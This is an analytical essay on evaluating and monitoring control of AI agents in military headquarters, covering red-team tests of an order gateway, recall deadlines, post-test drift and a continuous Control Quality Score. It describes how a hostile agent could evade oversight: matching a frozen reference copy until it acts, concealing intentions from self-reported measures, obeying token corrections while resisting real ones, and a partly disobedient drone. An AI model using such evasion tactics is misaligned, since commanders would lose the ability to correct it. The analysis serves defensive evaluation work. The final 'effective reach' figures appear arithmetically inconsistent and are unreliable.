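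A group can also produce a harmful plan without an attacker. In the planning example, the supply, strike and intelligence subagents may each produce a sound plan while assuming different positions for the same units, and the conflict appears only when the orchestrator combines the plans. Staff officers used to find such conflicts when they coordinated their plans. If the orchestrator takes over that work, the headquarters loses a check that may never have been listed as a safeguard.

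Evaluators can test the whole group of agents by inserting known errors where one agent hands work to another, recording how far each error spreads, and repeating the test whenever an agent joins or leaves. Richard and colleagues recommend all of these steps, but they also cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs, so the test results may be hard to interpret.

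A group test would therefore need roughly 1,100 runs of each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in successful attacks from 2 to 4 percent. That is feasible in a software sandbox but not in an exercise where every run takes a human staff half a day, so evaluators will probably have to test the software at length and the complete headquarters only a few times.

### Whether the test counts the right harm

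Control evaluations often use a proxy for harm, such as whether a forbidden command went through. In a command network, the harm also depends on how long a wrong order remains in effect.

Suppose the screening unit receives a false order 60 minutes before the main force is due to move, and leaves at once. The unit needs as long to return as it has spent travelling, so the staff have only 30 minutes to catch the mistake, not the full hour. If they notice after 40 minutes, the unit will return 20 minutes late.

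The time available to recall an order can have a large effect on a safeguard's measured performance. Suppose the main force moves an hour after an order is issued, but the order can be recalled only in the first half hour. If the time staff take to notice a problem follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 minutes, they will notice within the hour in 86 percent of cases, but within the half hour in only 63 percent. A tester who counted every detection before the main force moved as a success would report a failure rate of 14 percent, when the actual rate would be 37 percent. For an order to launch a missile, there may be no time for recall at all.

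The difference between software and military harm is one of degree. Nobody can recall stolen data or an email that someone has read. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), raters compared how well agents limited the damage after something had gone wrong, and one preferred an agent partly because it produced a report on the emails that had gone out. The report might help the victims, but it could not undo the sending. Conversely, a military staff can cancel many orders without loss if it notices the mistake before anyone acts on them.

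Evaluators can therefore improve the premise by counting the wrong orders that staff fail to withdraw in time to prevent harm, instead of counting the commands that go through. This requires a deadline for withdrawing each order, which an experienced operations officer could estimate before the test.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a scale for how irreversible an agent's actions are, from 0 for a read-only database query to 1 for transmitting authority to release a weapon. Once the agent's total score reaches a budget set by the commander, a person has to authorise any further action. The scale accounts for how urgently someone would need to reverse an action, but it fixes the score for each kind of action in advance. An order to move a screening force is easy to reverse the day before an attack but may be impossible to reverse in time half an hour before it, so a useful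 score would have to change with the operation.

### Whether anything changes after the test

Armed forces usually repeat a test when somebody declares a change, such as a new software version. But an agent with memory can change without anyone declaring it. In the maritime scenario of Richard and colleagues, the agent's behaviour can change as it accumulates inferences, but the records still show the certified version, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the memory would keep the agent as it was when tested, but would also remove the continuity that the commander wanted.

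Part of this objection has a good answer. Drift in the agent's habits or goals does not by itself invalidate the result of a control evaluation, and evaluators can account for what the agent has learned about the officers by giving the red team the agent's memory.

The reply does not cover changes in the agent's surroundings, some of which are likely. CNAS expects growing pressure to give more capable systems wider access, because a planning agent is more useful when it connects directly to command systems. Army Cyber Command also plans to loosen its agents' restrictions step by step, and a result obtained under the old restrictions would not apply to the new ones.

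If there is a 5 percent chance each week that somebody adds a link, widens a permission or replaces the model, the tested arrangement has about a 26 percent chance of lasting six months unchanged. Most of these changes may be harmless, but the evaluator has to examine them to find out.

Richard and colleagues therefore argue that the decision to field an agent has to be kept under review. They suggest giving test evidence an expiry date and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They also borrow methods from other fields, such as medical device regulation, where regulators can approve a limited range of future changes in advance. Doing the same for agents would spare a headquarters a full test after every minor update.

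Another suggestion is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed its tests. Staff would periodically give the copy a sample of the live agent's inputs and compare the two agents' outputs. A growing difference would be a reason to investigate. This should work well for gradual drift, but a hostile agent could match the copy in every comparison until it chose to act.

### Measuring control while the agent is in service

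Sahoo proposes to measure human control continuously, which might solve the problem of ageing evidence. The proposal centres on a Control Quality Score:

CQS(t) = min(n₁(t), n₂(t), n₃(t), n₄(t), n₅(t), n₆(t))

Each of the six measures runs from 0 to 1. They are:

- how closely the agent's interpretation of its instructions matches the operator's intention
- how much its behaviour changes when an operator corrects it
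- how closely its beliefs match the operator's
- how much of its budget for irreversible actions remains
- how recently the operator confirmed what it is doing
- what share of a group of agents responds properly

Sahoo treats control as only as strong as its weakest part, so the score equals the lowest of the six. As the score falls, software outside the agent restricts what the agent may do.

| Score | Response |
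|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | The mission continues with routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | The operators check the agent more often |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | The agent may take only reversible actions |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | The agent may only protect itself and hold position, and needs approval for each action |
| Below 0.2 | The agent goes into a predefined safe state, such as returning to base |

Sahoo illustrates the score with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes, false sensor data from an enemy leads three drones to believe an important target is nearby, and the score falls to 0.64. Five minutes later, the commander tells the drones to ignore the target. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere, and the score falls to 0.58, which limits all eight drones to reversible actions. The commander then resets that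 drone's beliefs about the target, and by minute 45 the score is back at 0.86.

All of these numbers are hypothetical, and Sahoo accepts that the measures still need calibration, which could change the outcome considerably. At minute 28, Sahoo converts the disobedient drone's 40 percent response into a value of 0.67, which implies a target response of 60 percent. The figures for the start of the mission imply a target of 100 percent, which would have made the value 0.40 and put the drones on the edge of having to hold position.

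The recovery at minute 45 is also less reassuring than it looks, because the score improved without anyone undoing anything. The score is the lowest of the six measures, so the measure for irreversible actions must have risen from 0.71 at minute 33 to at least 0.86 by minute 45. Irreversible actions only accumulate, so the commander must have replenished the budget, which Sahoo's rules permit.

A budget can also be too large. Each drone has a budget of 5. If an agent with that budget could authorise weapons releases, and its other measures stayed high, it could transmit three authorisations before its score fell to 0.4 and the software limited it to reversible actions. A commander would need a separate rule for weapons releases.

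The proposal has an advantage over a one-off test, because it might reveal within minutes that an agent had stopped responding to corrections. It is less suitable for an agent that conceals its intentions, because several measures rely on the agent's own reports of its beliefs and plans. Sahoo also wants operators to send small test corrections that look like routine commands, but these are harmless by design, and an agent that obeys them might still resist a correction that matters. In the detailed description of the budget, the agent keeps the running total, but a control evaluation would require the gateway to keep it.

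An enemy could also feed in false data to lower the score, causing the safeguards to restrict agents that are working properly. Sahoo calls this "denial of governance." Varying the thresholds unpredictably would make the attack harder. But a commander who suspected one would be tempted to override the restrictions, which would also release any agent that really was hostile.

Some missions leave little to measure. The Army wants its offensive ECHOTRIBBLE agents to send few reports and to delete themselves when they finish, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). Under Sahoo's rules, an agent that stayed silent for too long would score 0 and have to go into its safe state. If it had deleted itself, investigators might have no record of where it had been.

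For a control evaluation, continuously measuring the safeguards would be more useful than continuously measuring the agent. The staff could compare the live connections with the approved list every day, insert test proposals into the officers' ordinary work, and have a red team attack the gateway every month. These measurements would not depend on the agent's honesty, and they would show whether the failure rates from the original test still applied.

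### A broad claim and a narrow claim

In the battalion example, the sandbox result cannot support a broad claim such as "This agent's effective reach is limited to four battalions." That claim covers every future model and link, and any advice an officer might accept, but the red team only tried to send direct orders.

A narrower claim would be that, with the current model and gateway rules and the 14 connections on the approved list, the red team's attack policies would get a direct order past the gateway to one of the other eight battalions in fewer than 2 percent of attempts. The claim would expire on 31 January 2027, or earlier if the model, rules or list changes. Five successes in 1,000 independent attempts are good evidence for this claim, as long as the headquarters runs the same gateway software and somebody has checked the connections. One officer should be responsible for withdrawing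 the claim when it expires.

Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about testing in general. They derive ten assurance claims, which cover whether testers can specify what an agent should do, track how it changes, and understand how agents behave together. They find that public evidence does not support broad claims about a whole system, but that some narrow claims could be supported if the methods mature. These include the claims that software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect, as the gateway does, and that the agent works only within a defined mission.

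The idea of a defined mission comes partly from self-driving cars, whose developers specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. Richard and colleagues warn that military operations are harder to specify, because an enemy will try to create conditions that the testers left out. A claim about routine resupply may therefore be easier to defend than one about a contested river crossing.

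The buyer may want to allow for stronger attackers and worse conditions than those in the test. If a better attacker, worse-maintained safeguards and late recalls each doubled the success rate, the 0.5 percent in the sandbox would become 4 percent in the headquarters. That would still be acceptable to a buyer who could tolerate 5 percent. But no such margin covers a network link that the sandbox left out, because the link may lead to units that were not in the test.

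Evaluators also have to combine a narrow claim about the gateway with evidence about the officer. Suppose the agent makes one direct attempt at each of the eight battalions, and each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success. It also sends the officer one harmful recommendation about each battalion, and the officer passes each one with a probability of 20 percent. The agent's expected effective reach is then about 5.7 battalions. Cutting the success rate of direct attempts to 0.2 percent would reduce this only to 5.6, while halving the officer's error rate would reduce it to 4.9. In this example, the sandbox provides its best evidence about the gateway, the route that contributes least to the agent's reach.
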